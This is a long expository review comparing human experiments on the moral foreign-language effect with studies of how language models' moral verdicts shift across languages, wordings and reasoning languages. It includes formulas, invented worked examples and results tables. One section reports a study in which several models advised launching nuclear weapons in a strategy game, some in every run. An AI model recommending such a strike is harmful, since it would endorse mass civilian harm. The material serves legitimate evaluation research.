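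In studies that used only personal dilemmas such as the footbridge, manipulations meant to stimulate deliberation had an estimated effect of 0.03 on verdicts, with a confidence interval extending up to 0.13. The average effect of a foreign language on such dilemmas is 0.32. Small studies with unfavorable results also seemed to be missing from the literature, and correcting for this brought the overall estimate for the manipulations to zero or slightly below. Some of the manipulations may not have worked, but even in studies that checked and found that they had, the estimate was just 0.11. A foreign language would have to stimulate deliberation about three times as effectively as these manipulations to produce its usual effect on verdicts.

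If people reflect more in a foreign language, they should do better on short reasoning problems with a tempting wrong answer. The foreign-language readers in Costa and colleagues' second experiment did somewhat better, but Hu and colleagues cite two other studies that found no difference.

Hou and colleagues instead tested whether the foreign-language effect varied with people's cognitive control, the ability to override an automatic response. They measured this by asking participants to identify the color of printed words that named other colors. If the effect came from reasoning overriding emotion, it should have been larger in people with better cognitive control. It wasn't, but there was almost no overall effect, which again limits what we can conclude.

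### The cost of processing a foreign language

Dias Costa (2026), in *Does a Foreign Language Make Us More Rational*, also starts from the difficulty of using a foreign language but argues that it makes moral thinking poorer. Working in a weaker language uses up attention and leaves people with fewer words for what they think. They can still make the argument for pushing the man, that one person dies and five live, because it is short. It is harder to explain why using someone's body as a means is wrong, or why we shouldn't simply add up deaths across different people. On this view, people favor pushing the man more often in a foreign language because counting deaths is the argument they can still manage, not because they care more about outcomes.

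The account predicts that people who find the language harder will give less developed reasons, even when they reach the same verdict as others. The effect should be smaller for people who read the language better and larger in dilemmas like the footbridge. A distracting task should have a similar effect on people using their first language. Dias Costa proposes a five-item scheme for scoring the reasons people give, but the paper is theoretical and reports no new experiment.

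The evidence Dias Costa cites is indirect. In one study, groups who discussed dilemmas were more sensitive to consequences than individuals, but no more sensitive to norms. Dias Costa suggests that discussion favors arguments about outcomes because they are easier to put into words. This is plausible, but groups differ from individuals in many other ways. The paper also cites the 2024 meta-analysis as evidence that manipulating deliberation lowers the quality of moral judgment, but the meta-analysis measured which verdicts people gave, not the quality of their reasoning.

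One might also object that participants in most of these experiments only have to choose yes or no, so they don't need to put their objections into words. Dias Costa replies that people also find it harder to notice what they find hard to say. If so, a participant might feel some resistance to pushing the man but dismiss it because no clear reason comes to mind. Nobody seems to have tested this directly. An explanation based on processing difficulty is at least easier to apply to a language model than one based on childhood memories.

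### Separating harm from outcomes

In an ordinary footbridge experiment, all four accounts predict that more people will push. To tell the accounts apart, researchers need to know whether people have become less averse to causing harm or more concerned about outcomes. Process dissociation, which Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski adapted to moral dilemmas in 2013, estimates the two separately by adding a second version of each dilemma.

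Suppose a surgeon could end a comatose patient's life and use the organs to save five people. This is an incongruent dilemma, because concern for outcomes favors killing the patient, while aversion to harm favors refusing. In the congruent version, killing the patient would only relieve the symptoms of five people with a chronic illness, so both considerations favor refusing.

The method assumes that a person answers according to outcomes with probability U, refusing in the congruent version and accepting in the incongruent one. When outcomes don't settle the matter, the person refuses to cause harm in either version with probability D, and otherwise accepts it in both. This gives two equations for the probability of rejecting the harm:

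P(reject harm, congruent) = U + (1 − U) × D

P(reject harm, incongruent) = (1 − U) × D

Subtracting the second from the first leaves U, and dividing the second by 1 − U leaves D:

U = P(reject harm, congruent) − P(reject harm, incongruent)

D = P(reject harm, incongruent) / (1 − U)

Here is an invented example:

| | First language | Foreign language |
|---|---|---|
| Reject harm, congruent | 0.80 | 0.70 |
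| Reject harm, incongruent | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| U (concern for outcomes) | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| D (aversion to harm) | 0.71 | 0.58 |

Acceptance of the sacrifice in the incongruent dilemma rises from 50 to 58 percent entirely because aversion to harm weakens. Concern for saving lives (U) falls slightly. Researchers who used only this version might wrongly conclude that people care more about saving lives in a foreign language.

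The two concerns can also weaken together without changing the verdicts. If the foreign-language readers had rejected harm at rates of 0.65 and 0.50, U would be 0.15 and D would be 0.59, both lower than in the first language. But half of the readers would accept the sacrifice in either language, so the ordinary experiment would find no effect.

Poor comprehension can produce a similar pattern. Suppose one in five foreign-language readers doesn't follow the story and answers at random. The original rates of 0.80 and 0.50 become 0.74 and 0.50, which lowers U to 0.24 and D to 0.66. The group would seem to care less about both harm and outcomes, but only because some readers didn't understand the story.

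### A preference for doing nothing

Process dissociation still can't distinguish a person who objects to killing from one who simply dislikes intervening. The CNI model, a statistical model that Gawronski and colleagues introduced in 2017, measures a general preference for inaction (I) in addition to sensitivity to consequences (C) and sensitivity to moral norms (N).

It requires four versions of each dilemma. Gawronski and Ng give the example of a hospital director whose patient, a foreign student, has a contagious virus. In two versions, the director can stop the virus from spreading with a drug whose side effects will kill the student. In the other two, the student will die unless the director lets her leave quarantine for treatment at home, which may spread the virus. Within each pair, the virus is deadly to children and the elderly in one version and causes only stomach cramps in the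 other.

A director who thinks only about consequences will give the drug if the virus is deadly and let the student go home if it is mild. One who follows norms will never give the drug and will always let her go home. One who prefers inaction will do neither, however deadly the virus is.

The model treats these as steps. Consequences decide the answer with probability C. If they don't, norms decide it with probability N, and if norms don't either, the person chooses inaction with probability I. For the standard kind of dilemma, in which a forbidden act would save more people, this gives:

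P(accept the sacrifice) = C + (1 − C) × (1 − N) × (1 − I)

Acceptance can therefore rise because C is higher, N is lower or people are readier to act. A fall in C lowers acceptance and a fall in N raises it, so the two can cancel out, as falls in U and D can in process dissociation.

### What changes in a foreign language

Hayakawa and colleagues applied process dissociation to the foreign-language effect in 2017, and Białek, Paruzel-Czachura and Gawronski applied the CNI model in 2019. Nadarevic, Klein and Dierolf (2021), in *Does foreign language alter moral judgments?*, then ran two experiments with German speakers who read in German or English. Together with the later studies, they give a mixed picture of what a foreign language does:

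| Study | Method | Concern for outcomes | Concern about harm or norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hayakawa and colleagues | Process dissociation | Lower | Lower |
| Białek, Paruzel-Czachura and Gawronski | CNI model | Lower | Lower |
| Nadarevic and colleagues, experiment 1 | Both | No clear change | No clear change |
| Nadarevic and colleagues, experiment 2 | CNI model | Higher | No clear change |
| Kirova and colleagues | Process dissociation | No overall change | Lower |
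| Hu and colleagues, experiment 2 | Process dissociation | No clear change | No clear change |

The early studies found that aversion to harm and concern for outcomes both weakened in a foreign language, as they would if people were guessing. The changes were small. Nadarevic and colleagues report a pooled analysis by Białek's team in which every measure fell by between 0.20 and 0.29 standard deviations. In Hayakawa and colleagues' work, the fall in aversion to harm was the more robust of the two. There were also signs that concern for outcomes fell further in people who rated their foreign-language proficiency lower.

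Guessing doesn't explain the results of Kirova and colleagues. They gave ten pairs of dilemmas to 237 Russian students, in Russian or English, and excluded those who scored lowest on an English test. Acceptance of sacrifice in the incongruent versions rose from 42 percent in Russian to 50 percent in English. Aversion to harm was 0.35 standard deviations lower in English, while concern for outcomes was practically the same. Guessing would produce 50 percent acceptance, so it could explain the rise only if everyone answering in English had guessed, and their answers would then have shown no concern for outcomes.

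Concern for outcomes fell among the students with weaker English. Those who said they understood the English dilemmas better scored higher on both concerns. Difficulty with a language therefore seems to make people less concerned with outcomes, the opposite of what the deliberation account predicts.

Nadarevic and colleagues' second experiment, the exception in the table, found greater sensitivity to consequences in English. Its 505 participants each saw only four dilemmas. But the CNI model fitted the combined data poorly, and the first experiment had found slightly lower sensitivity in English. Neither experiment found an overall rise in sacrificial choices.

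The footbridge results from Nadarevic and colleagues show that a single small experiment can settle little. In their first experiment, with 64 participants, 4 percent of the English readers and 17 percent of the German readers approved of the push. In the second, 24 percent approved in English and 19 percent in German, but only 124 people saw the standard version. A five-point rise in a group that size is compatible both with no effect and with the 13-point rise that Costa and colleagues found in their first experiment. Nadarevic and colleagues conclude that any effect must be small or fragile. Their first experiment also had less than a one-in-five chance of detecting a change in aversion to harm as small as the one in the earlier studies.

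Some researchers suspect that the number of dilemmas matters. The two methods that best explain the effect require several versions of each story, so participants may judge 20 or more in a row. By the tenth hypothetical killing, people reading in their first language may be as unmoved as those reading in a foreign language. If so, these methods also tend to suppress the effect. Nobody has tested the idea properly, and Kirova and colleagues found an effect with 20 dilemmas.

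Białek and colleagues suggest why a foreign language should affect judgments in the footbridge dilemma even if it weakens the intuition against harm and the intuition in favor of saving more people by the same proportion. Suppose both intuitions have a strength of 8 in the switch dilemma. If a foreign language weakens each by a quarter, both drop to 6 and stay balanced. Pushing a man is more repellent, so in the footbridge dilemma the intuition against harm might start at 10 while the other still starts at 8. Weakening each by a quarter brings them to 7.5 and 6. The gap shrinks from 2 points to 1.5, so a few more people will push.

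The numbers are only an illustration. The Tanzanian experiment doesn't clearly support the explanation, because it detected no larger effect for the more direct harm. The Russian results also don't match an equal weakening of the two concerns, because only one of them changed overall.

### Which accounts survive

The deliberation account fits the evidence worst. People are slower in a foreign language, but in most of these studies they care no more about outcomes, and sometimes they care less. Making people deliberate in their first language also changes their verdicts too little to explain the foreign-language effect. A foreign language might still make some people reconsider their answers, as Hu and colleagues found in one of their experiments, but reconsidering can lead them to reject the sacrifice as easily as to accept it.

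Where the effect appears, weaker aversion to harm is the most likely reason. The emotion account and the norm account both predict this, and neither process dissociation nor the CNI model can separate them. A person who feels less horror at pushing and a person who is slower to recall the rule against it will give the same answers. The failed mediation test and the Venetian results count against emotion as the whole explanation. The evidence for norms rests on a few dilemmas, with the best evidence coming from the lost wallet. Emotion and norms may also be hard to separate in real life, because a child who hears "don't push your sister" from an angry parent learns the rule and the feeling at once.

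The effort of processing a foreign language accounts well for why people who struggle with the language are less concerned about outcomes. It may also contribute to the weaker aversion to harm. In Hu and colleagues' second experiment, people whose Spanish lagged further behind their English were less averse to harm. But Kirova and colleagues found no reliable sign that the drop in aversion was smaller in students with better English. Those students could read the dilemmas well enough to weigh the outcomes as they did in Russian, and they still objected less to the harm.

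## How far models' verdicts differ between languages

The human experiments compare groups because a person who has answered the footbridge dilemma in Spanish will remember it when asked again in English. A model has no memory of earlier conversations unless a developer provides it, so researchers can give it the same dilemma in a hundred languages and see which verdicts change.

### Flips, averages and distance from people

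The flip rate is the share of dilemmas whose verdict changes between two conditions. If a model answers 100 dilemmas in both English and Hindi and its verdicts differ on 12, the flip rate is 12 percent. The changed verdict on Li and colleagues' paternity-test story is one flip.

Verdicts can flip without changing the average. Here are invented results for 100 dilemmas:

| | Accepts in Hindi | Refuses in Hindi |
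|---|---|---|
| Accepts in English | 30 | 20 |
| Refuses in English | 20 | 30 |

The model accepts 50 sacrifices in each language, so its average verdict is the same, but 40 individual verdicts differ between the two. The average can change only if individual verdicts do, so if acceptance rises from 50 percent to 60, at least 10 percent of the verdicts must have changed.

The moral foreign-language effect is a change in people's average judgment, so testing for a counterpart in models requires comparing their average verdicts across languages. A user who wants to know whether she would have received different advice in Hindi needs the flip rate, which is how often a model's verdict on the same dilemma changes between languages.

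Other studies measure how far a model's answers are from people's, which can hide a difference between languages. Suppose 70 percent of people accept a sacrifice, while a model accepts it 60 percent of the time in English and 80 percent in Hindi. The model is 10 points away from people in both languages, yet its own answers differ by 20 points.

### A self-driving car in 107 languages

MultiTP, the self-driving-car test by Jin and colleagues, covers far more languages than any other test discussed here. It builds on the Moral Machine, a website that collected about 40 million answers to the same kind of dilemma from visitors in 233 countries and territories. Many of the researchers who ran the 42-country trolley study also ran the website.

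Jin and colleagues wrote 460 short scenarios in English and translated them with Google Translate. Each scenario names two groups, such as a boy and an elderly man, and the researchers presented them in both orders. That makes 98,440 questions across the 107 languages. Models often avoid choosing who should die, so the researchers wrote the start of each answer, up to the words "it should save", and let the model finish the sentence.

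Most scenarios vary one feature of the two groups at a time. This gives six numbers for each model and language, which together form its preference vector:

p = (p_species, p_gender, p_fitness, p_status, p_age, p_number)

Each number is the share of the relevant scenarios in which the model spares, in order, humans over pets, women over men, fit people over less fit ones, higher-status people over lower-status ones, the young over the old, and the larger group over the smaller. A p_age of 0.8 means the model spares the younger group in 80 percent of the scenarios about age.

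The misalignment score is the ordinary straight-line distance between the human vector, p_h, and the model's vector, p_m:

MIS = ‖p_h − p_m‖₂ = √[Σ (p_h,i − p_m,i)²]

A model that differs from people by 0.2 on each of the six preferences scores √(6 × 0.04), or about 0.49. Scores can range from 0 to √6 (about 2.45). The 19 models' average scores across languages, giving more weight to languages with more speakers, ranged from 0.55 (Llama 3.1 70B) to 1.45 (GPT-4o Mini).

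A low score doesn't necessarily reflect good moral judgment. Suppose 60 percent of people would spare the fitter group. A model that always spares it agrees with the majority every time but is 0.4 away from the human rate of 0.6, while a model that flips a coin is 0.1 away. GPT-4o Mini scored badly largely because it tended to give the same answer in every scenario of the same type.

Jin and colleagues measured how much language matters by calculating the standard deviation of each model's results across the 107 languages. It ranged from 14.7 for Microsoft's Phi-3.5 MoE to 24.7 for Google's Gemma 2 9B, with GPT-4 near the bottom at 15.8. These must be percentage points of preference, since the misalignment score itself can't exceed 2.45. But because the formula combines six preferences, a score of 15 could mean that each preference typically varies by 15 points between languages, or that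 all six together do, in which case each varies by only about 6 points. The scores are more useful for comparing models than for judging how much a model's answers differ between, say, Thai and Polish.

The researchers also grouped together languages in which a model showed similar preferences. Llama 3.1 70B had four groups. In the group that includes Dutch, Tamil and Yoruba, it gave more weight to the lives of pets, whereas in the other three it always spared the humans. In another group, which includes Hungarian, Thai and Zulu, it spared the fitter people only about half the time.

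These groups are hard to interpret because the sorting method always produces as many groups as the researcher requests, whether or not the languages fall into clusters, and because the groupings differ between models. For Llama 3.1 70B, English is in the same group as Hindi and Chinese. For GPT-4, English is grouped with Japanese and Yoruba, while Hindi and Chinese are grouped with German.

Jin and colleagues found no sign that models are further from human preferences in languages with fewer speakers. Across the 19 models, the correlation between misalignment and a language's number of speakers ranged from −0.07 to 0.09. Llama 3.1 70B's misalignment score was 0.58 in English, 0.68 in Spanish and 0.37 in Luxembourgish. The researchers take this as evidence against inequality between languages with a lot of training text and languages with little.

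However, the number of speakers is a poor measure of how much training text a language has. Hindi has several times as many speakers as German but much less text on the web. The result is also about distance from human answers, so the answers in two languages could still differ greatly. And a model that barely understood Luxembourgish might answer almost at random in that language, which can improve its misalignment score.

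### Earlier tests

At around the same time, Khandelwal, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Do Moral Judgment and Reasoning Capability of LLMs Change with Language?*, gave nine dilemmas about ordinary moral problems to GPT-4, ChatGPT and Llama 2 Chat. They used six languages but had to leave out Hindi for Llama. In one dilemma, a man can steal a drug to save his dying wife. In another, a software engineer has to choose between fixing an urgent privacy bug and officiating at his best friend's wedding. The models could also answer that they couldn't decide.

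GPT-4's verdicts were the most consistent across languages. All three models agreed in every language that an employer should hire a minority candidate despite the community's prejudice. Verdicts varied most on whether students should occupy a university building to protest against the Vietnam War. The study used nine dilemmas, so a single changed verdict is 11 percent of the test, and the results give only a rough idea of how common such changes are.

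The dilemmas came from the Defining Issues Test, a psychological questionnaire that also scores reasons. After giving a verdict, the respondent picks the four most important of twelve considerations, which receive 40, 30, 20 and 10 points in order of importance. The main score is the total given to considerations of general principle rather than self-interest or social convention. Models scored lowest in Hindi and Swahili, though GPT-4's score in Hindi was still above 40, within the usual range for adults.

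Four of the researchers concluded in a companion paper the same year that models' ethical reasoning depends on the prompting language. Farid and colleagues later found conflicting verdicts on parallel scenarios in six languages. By then it was fairly clear that verdicts differed between languages in models up to about 2024. Those models were much weaker than current ones, especially outside English, so the differences might have disappeared as models improved.

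### Do newer models still differ?

Models' verdicts differ between languages, although in the largest recent test the language matters less than the choice of model. In *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, Huang, Lu and Cai (2026) collected 1.1 million replies from eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6.1 sol. The models judged up to 105 short stories in English, Chinese, German, Japanese, Korean and French. The stories include clear wrongs, acceptable behavior and cases open to dispute.

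For each story, Huang and colleagues asked the question in opposite ways, such as "Was what Finn did wrong?" and "Was what Finn did right?", and combined the answers into a score between 0 and 1. Scores for the same story differed by 0.10 on average when one model judged it in two languages, and by 0.15 when two models judged it in the same language. The average of 0.10 could come from a complete reversal on one story in ten or from a slight shift on every story. The models agreed most on clearly wrong acts, which almost all of them condemned in every language.

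A model's peculiarities also carry over from one language to another. The researchers removed whatever the eight models had in common in each language and compared what was left. In 39 of the 48 combinations of model and language, the closest match was the same model in a different language. Random matching would produce about five. When the models replied in a free sentence instead of choosing a lettered statement, the number fell from 39 to 15. The resemblance ranged from very strong in GPT-6.1 sol to weak in Qwen3.8-27B.

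Tests of broader values give similar results. *GYROval* (2026) compared eleven models on translated questions about cultural values and found that scores shifted with the language, while the ranking of the models mostly stayed the same. Repeating the test in one language changed a score by at most 0.0013, so chance variation between runs can't explain the shifts. Some shifts were still very small, such as those of 0.009 to 0.020 for two models from the Russian company Yandex. *Multilingual Large Language Models and cultural diversity* (Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli, 2026) also found that a model's civic and moral judgments varied clearly between languages.

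Averages like these can conceal a dramatic change in a particular case. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed country in a strategy game against an opponent that could not retaliate. The instructions told the model that its leaders expected to win and did not mention civilians or morality. In one version the country was already winning comfortably, so a nuclear launch was unnecessary. Each figure below is the percentage of 30 runs of that version in which the model launched:

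| Model | English | Japanese | French | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 53 | 13 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 79 | 85 | 68 | 82 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 97 | 100 | 93 |

Switching from English to French stopped Claude Sonnet 4.6 from launching at all but made Gemini Pro 3.1 launch every time. Models therefore don't generally become more willing or less willing to launch outside English.

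GPT-5.2 and three other models launched in almost every run, so we can't tell from these results whether language affects their decisions. The human experiments with the switch dilemma have the same problem. A less one-sided game might reveal a difference.

A game that rewards winning is also quite different from the footbridge dilemma. Claude may launch in English because it treats the task as an exercise in strategy, and hold back in Japanese only because it treats the task as a moral question. That difference would still matter to anyone using the model for advice, but it would not mean that the model weighs the same moral considerations differently in each language.

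### Refusals and the wording of the question

A model's refusal to answer a dilemma can be mistaken for a verdict against the sacrifice. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, shows how easily this happens, using only English. An earlier study had reported that GPT-4o gave fewer "utilitarian" answers than one of OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The earlier study's prompt named the trolley problem without describing it and asked "Should I pull the lever?"

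Himmelreich repeated the test with other wordings. The percentages below show how often each model answered yes to the sacrifice:

| Model and dilemma | Named only, "Should I?" | Described in full | "Is it morally permissible?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, switch | 14 | 100 | 99 |
| GPT-4o, footbridge | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, switch | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-4o-mini, footbridge | 7 | 0 | 92 |
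| o3-mini, switch | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| o3-mini, footbridge | 2 | 71 | 53 |

With the original wording, GPT-4o answered yes to the switch dilemma 14 percent of the time and no 17 percent of the time, and it refused or gave no clear answer the other 69 percent. When the wording changed, it almost always approved of pulling the lever, so the low rate of yes answers to the original wording doesn't show that it strongly opposed doing so.

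Himmelreich attributes the refusals to the request for advice in "Should I?" That may be part of the reason, but describing the scenario in full also removed the refusals, apparently without changing the question. The questions also aren't quite equivalent. Someone can consistently think that pushing the man is permissible and still not advise anyone to do it, so GPT-4o-mini's jump from 0 to 92 percent on the footbridge need not be a contradiction.

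A model may refuse to answer more often in one language than another, which can distort comparisons between them. Suppose a model approves of the sacrifice in 80 percent of the dilemmas it answers, in both English and Swahili, but refuses half of the dilemmas in English and a tenth of them in Swahili. Its share of yes answers across all the dilemmas will be 40 percent in English and 72 percent in Swahili, and a researcher could mistake this for a 32-point difference in moral outlook. Discarding the refusals would solve the problem in this example, but not if the model refused mainly the dilemmas where it would have said no, so it is safer to report refusals separately.

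Comparisons between languages can also mislead if the tests are run at different times. GPT-4o's yes rate on the original switch question fell from 30 percent to 14 percent in nine days, although Himmelreich used the same prompt and the same version of the model. A change in the software around the model may be responsible. If a researcher had tested English in the first week and Hindi in the second, the drop would have looked like an effect of Hindi.

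A yes or no can mean different things in different languages. In English, someone who thinks Finn acted wrongly will usually answer yes to "Wasn't what Finn did wrong?" But the Japanese word for yes, *hai*, can confirm a negative statement, so a Japanese speaker who answers *hai* to "Do you not agree?" may mean that she doesn't agree. A study that counts every yes as agreement would then record opposite verdicts when the judgments are the same.

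Huang and colleagues interpreted each reply twice, first by applying a fixed rule to the opening yes or no and then by using another model to classify the whole sentence. The two interpretations disagreed for 3.3 percent of replies to ordinary questions and 31.3 percent of replies to negative ones. The problem also occurs outside Japanese, and models handle it differently. In English, a yes to "Don't you think?" almost always came with a sentence expressing agreement, whereas a yes to "Do you not agree?" usually came with one expressing disagreement.

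Ordinary questions have a smaller bias. Every model leaned toward answering no in every language, whichever way the question was worded. On average, the models were 22 points less likely to endorse a judgment when asked about it than when asked about its opposite. The size of this bias depended on the model and language, so comparing the number of yeses to "Was it wrong?" in two languages can show a difference unrelated to how the models judge Finn's case. Asking the question both ways and averaging the answers largely removes the problem.

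### How much do verdicts change within one language?

Rewording a dilemma in the same language can also flip a model's verdict. Translation always changes the wording, so some verdicts would flip between English and Hindi even if the language itself made no difference. To measure the effect of language, a researcher has to know how often verdicts flip between paraphrases in the same language.

Suppose a researcher writes 200 dilemmas in two wordings in English and two in Hindi, and a model answers all four versions. These results are invented:

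| Comparison | Different verdicts | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two English wordings | 30 of 200 | 15% |
| Two Hindi wordings | 42 of 200 | 21% |
| English and Hindi, averaged over the four pairings | 50 of 200 | 25% |

Twenty-five percent of verdicts change between English and Hindi, but 18 percent change on average even when the language stays the same. The remaining 7 percentage points could be due to language.

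The direction of the flips also matters. If the flip rate between languages had also been 18 percent, or 36 verdicts, language could still have changed the acceptance rate more than rewording did. Rewording might turn 18 refusals into acceptances and 18 acceptances into refusals, leaving the acceptance rate unchanged. Switching to Hindi might turn 34 refusals into acceptances and only 2 acceptances into refusals, which would raise the rate by 16 points. Comparing only the flip rates would not reveal this substantial effect of language.

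Within English, how often verdicts flip depends heavily on what changes in the text. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) had four models assign blame in 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Minor edits, such as changing the weather or removing one sentence, flipped 7.5 percent of verdicts. That is little more than expected by chance, because the models changed their verdicts in 4 to 13 percent of cases when given the identical text again. Retelling the story from another point of view, or without the forum's typical language, flipped 24.3 percent.

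A translation may be more like the retelling than the change of weather. A translator into German has to decide whether the characters address each other formally, and a casual complaint can easily end up sounding like a report. If so, a flip rate of 20 percent between English and German would be unremarkable for these models. The comparison is only approximate, because the models chose among five verdicts, which gave them more ways to change their answer than a yes-or-no question would.

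The layout of a prompt can change a model's verdict even when the story stays the same. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, tested models on scenarios like those of the Moral Machine. Changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" changed 20 percent of the answers from Llama 3.1 70B, and changing the symbols that separate parts of the prompt changed 11 percent. Some of these answers might have changed anyway, because the researchers used a setting that makes output partly random.

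Llama 3.1 70B looks much steadier in MultiTP, where it changed its answer 5 percent of the time when the two groups swapped places, compared with 19 percent for the same kind of swap in Oh and Demberg's test. MultiTP used no case labels and turned off the randomness in the model's output, which probably explains much of the difference.

Jin and colleagues also tested five paraphrases of the opening sentence on two Llama 3 models in 14 languages. The models gave the same answer to any two paraphrases about 81 percent of the time, so rewording within a language flipped the verdict roughly 19 percent of the time. At least four of the five paraphrases got the same answer in 75.9 percent of cases, compared with 37.5 percent if the models had guessed between the two options. The answers are therefore far from random, but wording could account for a sizable part of the variation between MultiTP's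 languages. The paper reports that variation as a standard deviation, not a flip rate, so the 19 percent can't be subtracted from it.

When Huang and colleagues let models answer in a free sentence, the models' story scores differed by 0.07 on average between languages. Within a single language, asking a negative question and requiring the reply to start with yes or no typically also moved the scores by 0.07, even when the researchers judged the whole sentence. These models' judgments therefore seem to vary about as much with the form of the question as with its language, although the two figures come from slightly different calculations.

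In Touchent's nuclear game, changing the prompt's wording had a larger effect than changing its language. Claude Sonnet 4.6's launch rate was 40 points lower in Japanese than in English, a difference too large to be chance. But adding an instruction to write all analysis in English raised the rate on the English prompt by 53 points, from 40 percent to 93 percent, so the 40 percent is not a fixed property of the model.

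The best check of this kind comes from politics. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) gave five models, including GPT-5.2, a 62-statement political questionnaire in English, Spanish and French. In four or five of the ten possible pairs of models, which model was more left-wing or more libertarian changed between English and Spanish or French. Some of those pairs were close to begin with.

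Levy Yeyati and colleagues then repeated the test with new translations, with paraphrases in all three languages and with a different questionnaire. Differences between the languages remained each time, so they didn't depend on a single translation. But particular shifts changed in size, and some reversed direction. A study with one wording per language could therefore detect a real difference in a model's French answers but get its direction wrong.

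## Language of the question and language of the reasoning

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. When a researcher translates a whole prompt from English into Chinese, the model reads the dilemma in Chinese and may also reason in Chinese. If the verdict changes, either could be the cause. The Chinese text may have given a different impression of the characters, or the model may have understood the story the same way but reasoned about it differently.

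Models do not always reason in the language of the question. *When Models Reason in Your Language* (2025) reports that they did so only about 45 to 50 percent of the time under ordinary prompts, and otherwise reasoned in English or Chinese. When a researcher compares a model's French and English verdicts, the model may therefore have reasoned in English for both.

### Crossing the two languages

Li and colleagues gave the model each story in English or Chinese and separately instructed it to reason in English or Chinese, testing all four combinations. They used 847 personal conflicts from Reddit and 1,048 dilemmas from a Chinese test, rewriting the latter as similar first-person posts. The model decided whether the writer had acted wrongly (a harsh verdict) or reasonably (a lenient one).

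Nine models completed all four combinations. Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini did not reason in Chinese even when told to, and two other models don't write out their reasoning. Li and colleagues tested these four only with everything in English or everything in Chinese.

Let Y(q, r) be the percentage of harsh verdicts when the question is in language q and the reasoning in language r, with E for English and C for Chinese. The effect of each language is the average size of the change when only that language changes:

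Question effect = ½ × ( |Y(C,E) − Y(E,E)| + |Y(C,C) − Y(E,C)| )

Reasoning effect = ½ × ( |Y(E,C) − Y(E,E)| + |Y(C,C) − Y(C,E)| )

Here is an invented example:

| Harsh verdicts | English reasoning | Chinese reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| English question | 50% | 42% |
| Chinese question | 48% | 39% |

Changing the question from English to Chinese lowers the rate by 2 points when the reasoning is in English and by 3 when it is in Chinese, so the average question effect is 2.5 points. Changing the reasoning from English to Chinese lowers the rate by 8 points when the question is in English and by 9 when it is in Chinese, so the average reasoning effect is 8.5 points. A researcher who translated the whole prompt would see only the combined drop from 50 percent to 39.

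The formulas ignore direction, so a model that becomes harsher and one that becomes more lenient can have the same score. The scores also can't be negative, which means random variation alone will produce an effect somewhat above zero.

### More lenient in Chinese

Li and colleagues report an average reasoning effect of 7.2 points on the Reddit stories and a question effect of 3.5. On the Chinese stories, the effects were 6.9 and 3.3 points.

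The ratio of two to one is approximate. An appendix lists each model's rate of harsh verdicts, and applying the formulas to those rates gives a reasoning-language effect of 11.3 points and a question-language effect of 7.2 for the Reddit stories, and 6.2 and 2.0 for the Chinese ones. Some of the Reddit rates must be wrong, because they imply that changing the reasoning language moved Grok 4's rate by 19 points, while the paper states that this change flipped only 12 percent of its verdicts. The reasoning effect is still larger on either set of figures.

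Models were generally more lenient in Chinese. When the question and the reasoning both changed from English to Chinese, the 13 models' average rate of harsh verdicts on the Reddit stories fell from 39.6 percent to 33.7 percent. Nine models became more lenient on these stories, and 12 did on the Chinese stories. The Reddit community had judged 53.6 percent of the writers harshly, so even in English the models were more lenient than the community.

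The effects vary widely between models. On the Reddit stories, the reasoning effect was more than 20 points for Ernie 4.5, a fairly small Chinese model, while both effects were below 3 points for Claude Sonnet 4.

To find out whether the models' priorities had changed as well, Li and colleagues related the verdicts to the moral foundations in each story, with authority split into family and institutional authority. For each model and combination of languages, they fitted the equation

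log[P / (1 − P)] = β₀ + Σ β_d × score_d

where P is the probability of a harsh verdict and score_d is the story's score on foundation d. Each β_d measures how strongly that foundation goes with harsher or more lenient verdicts, and β₀ is the model's general tendency to be harsh.

The order of the foundations stayed much the same, with an average rank correlation (ρ) of 0.88, where 1 means an identical order. Most of the change was in the general tendency. For Ernie on English Reddit stories, β₀ fell from 0.218 with English reasoning to −0.729 with Chinese reasoning. Taken alone, those values correspond to harsh verdicts 55 and 33 percent of the time. Ernie's coefficient for care hardly moved, from −0.759 to −0.753.

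This suggests that a model applies similar priorities in both languages but has a different threshold for blaming someone. The evidence is fairly coarse, because each ranking contains only seven items and the scores describe the stories, not the model's arguments. Those arguments could differ a great deal in individual cases. In one case, a woman had told her parents about her brother's secret daughter. A model working entirely in English condemned her for violating his privacy, but in Chinese it excused her because she had acted out of concern for the family.

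### Why flips and averages disagree

Measured by how many verdicts flip, however, the question language matters at least as much as the reasoning language. On the Reddit stories, changing only the question language flipped about 18.3 percent of verdicts, and changing only the reasoning language flipped 17.8 percent. On the Chinese stories, the figures were about 16 and 13 percent.

The two measures disagree because of the direction of the flips. In a closer analysis of eight models on the Reddit stories, Li and colleagues compared 13,017 pairs of verdicts that differed only in the reasoning language, and the verdict flipped in 2,518 of them. Moving from English to Chinese reasoning turned 1,710 harsh verdicts lenient and 808 lenient verdicts harsh. The difference of 902 is 6.9 percent of all pairs, which matches the reported reasoning effect.

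Verdict flips caused by the question language mostly canceled out. Some models judged the stories more harshly in Chinese and others more leniently, and a regression on all the verdicts showed no reliable overall direction.

Many of the flips may have little to do with language. Li and colleagues ran each combination only once, so they can't say how many verdicts would have changed on an identical second run. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, using stories from the same kind of Reddit forum, found that 4 to 13 percent of verdicts changed when they repeated a run. Changing the language of both the question and the reasoning flipped a little over a fifth of the Reddit verdicts, hardly more than changing one. The same close cases probably flip whenever anything in the prompt changes. Random flips can't explain the greater leniency, though, because they would push a blame rate of 40 percent up toward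 50.

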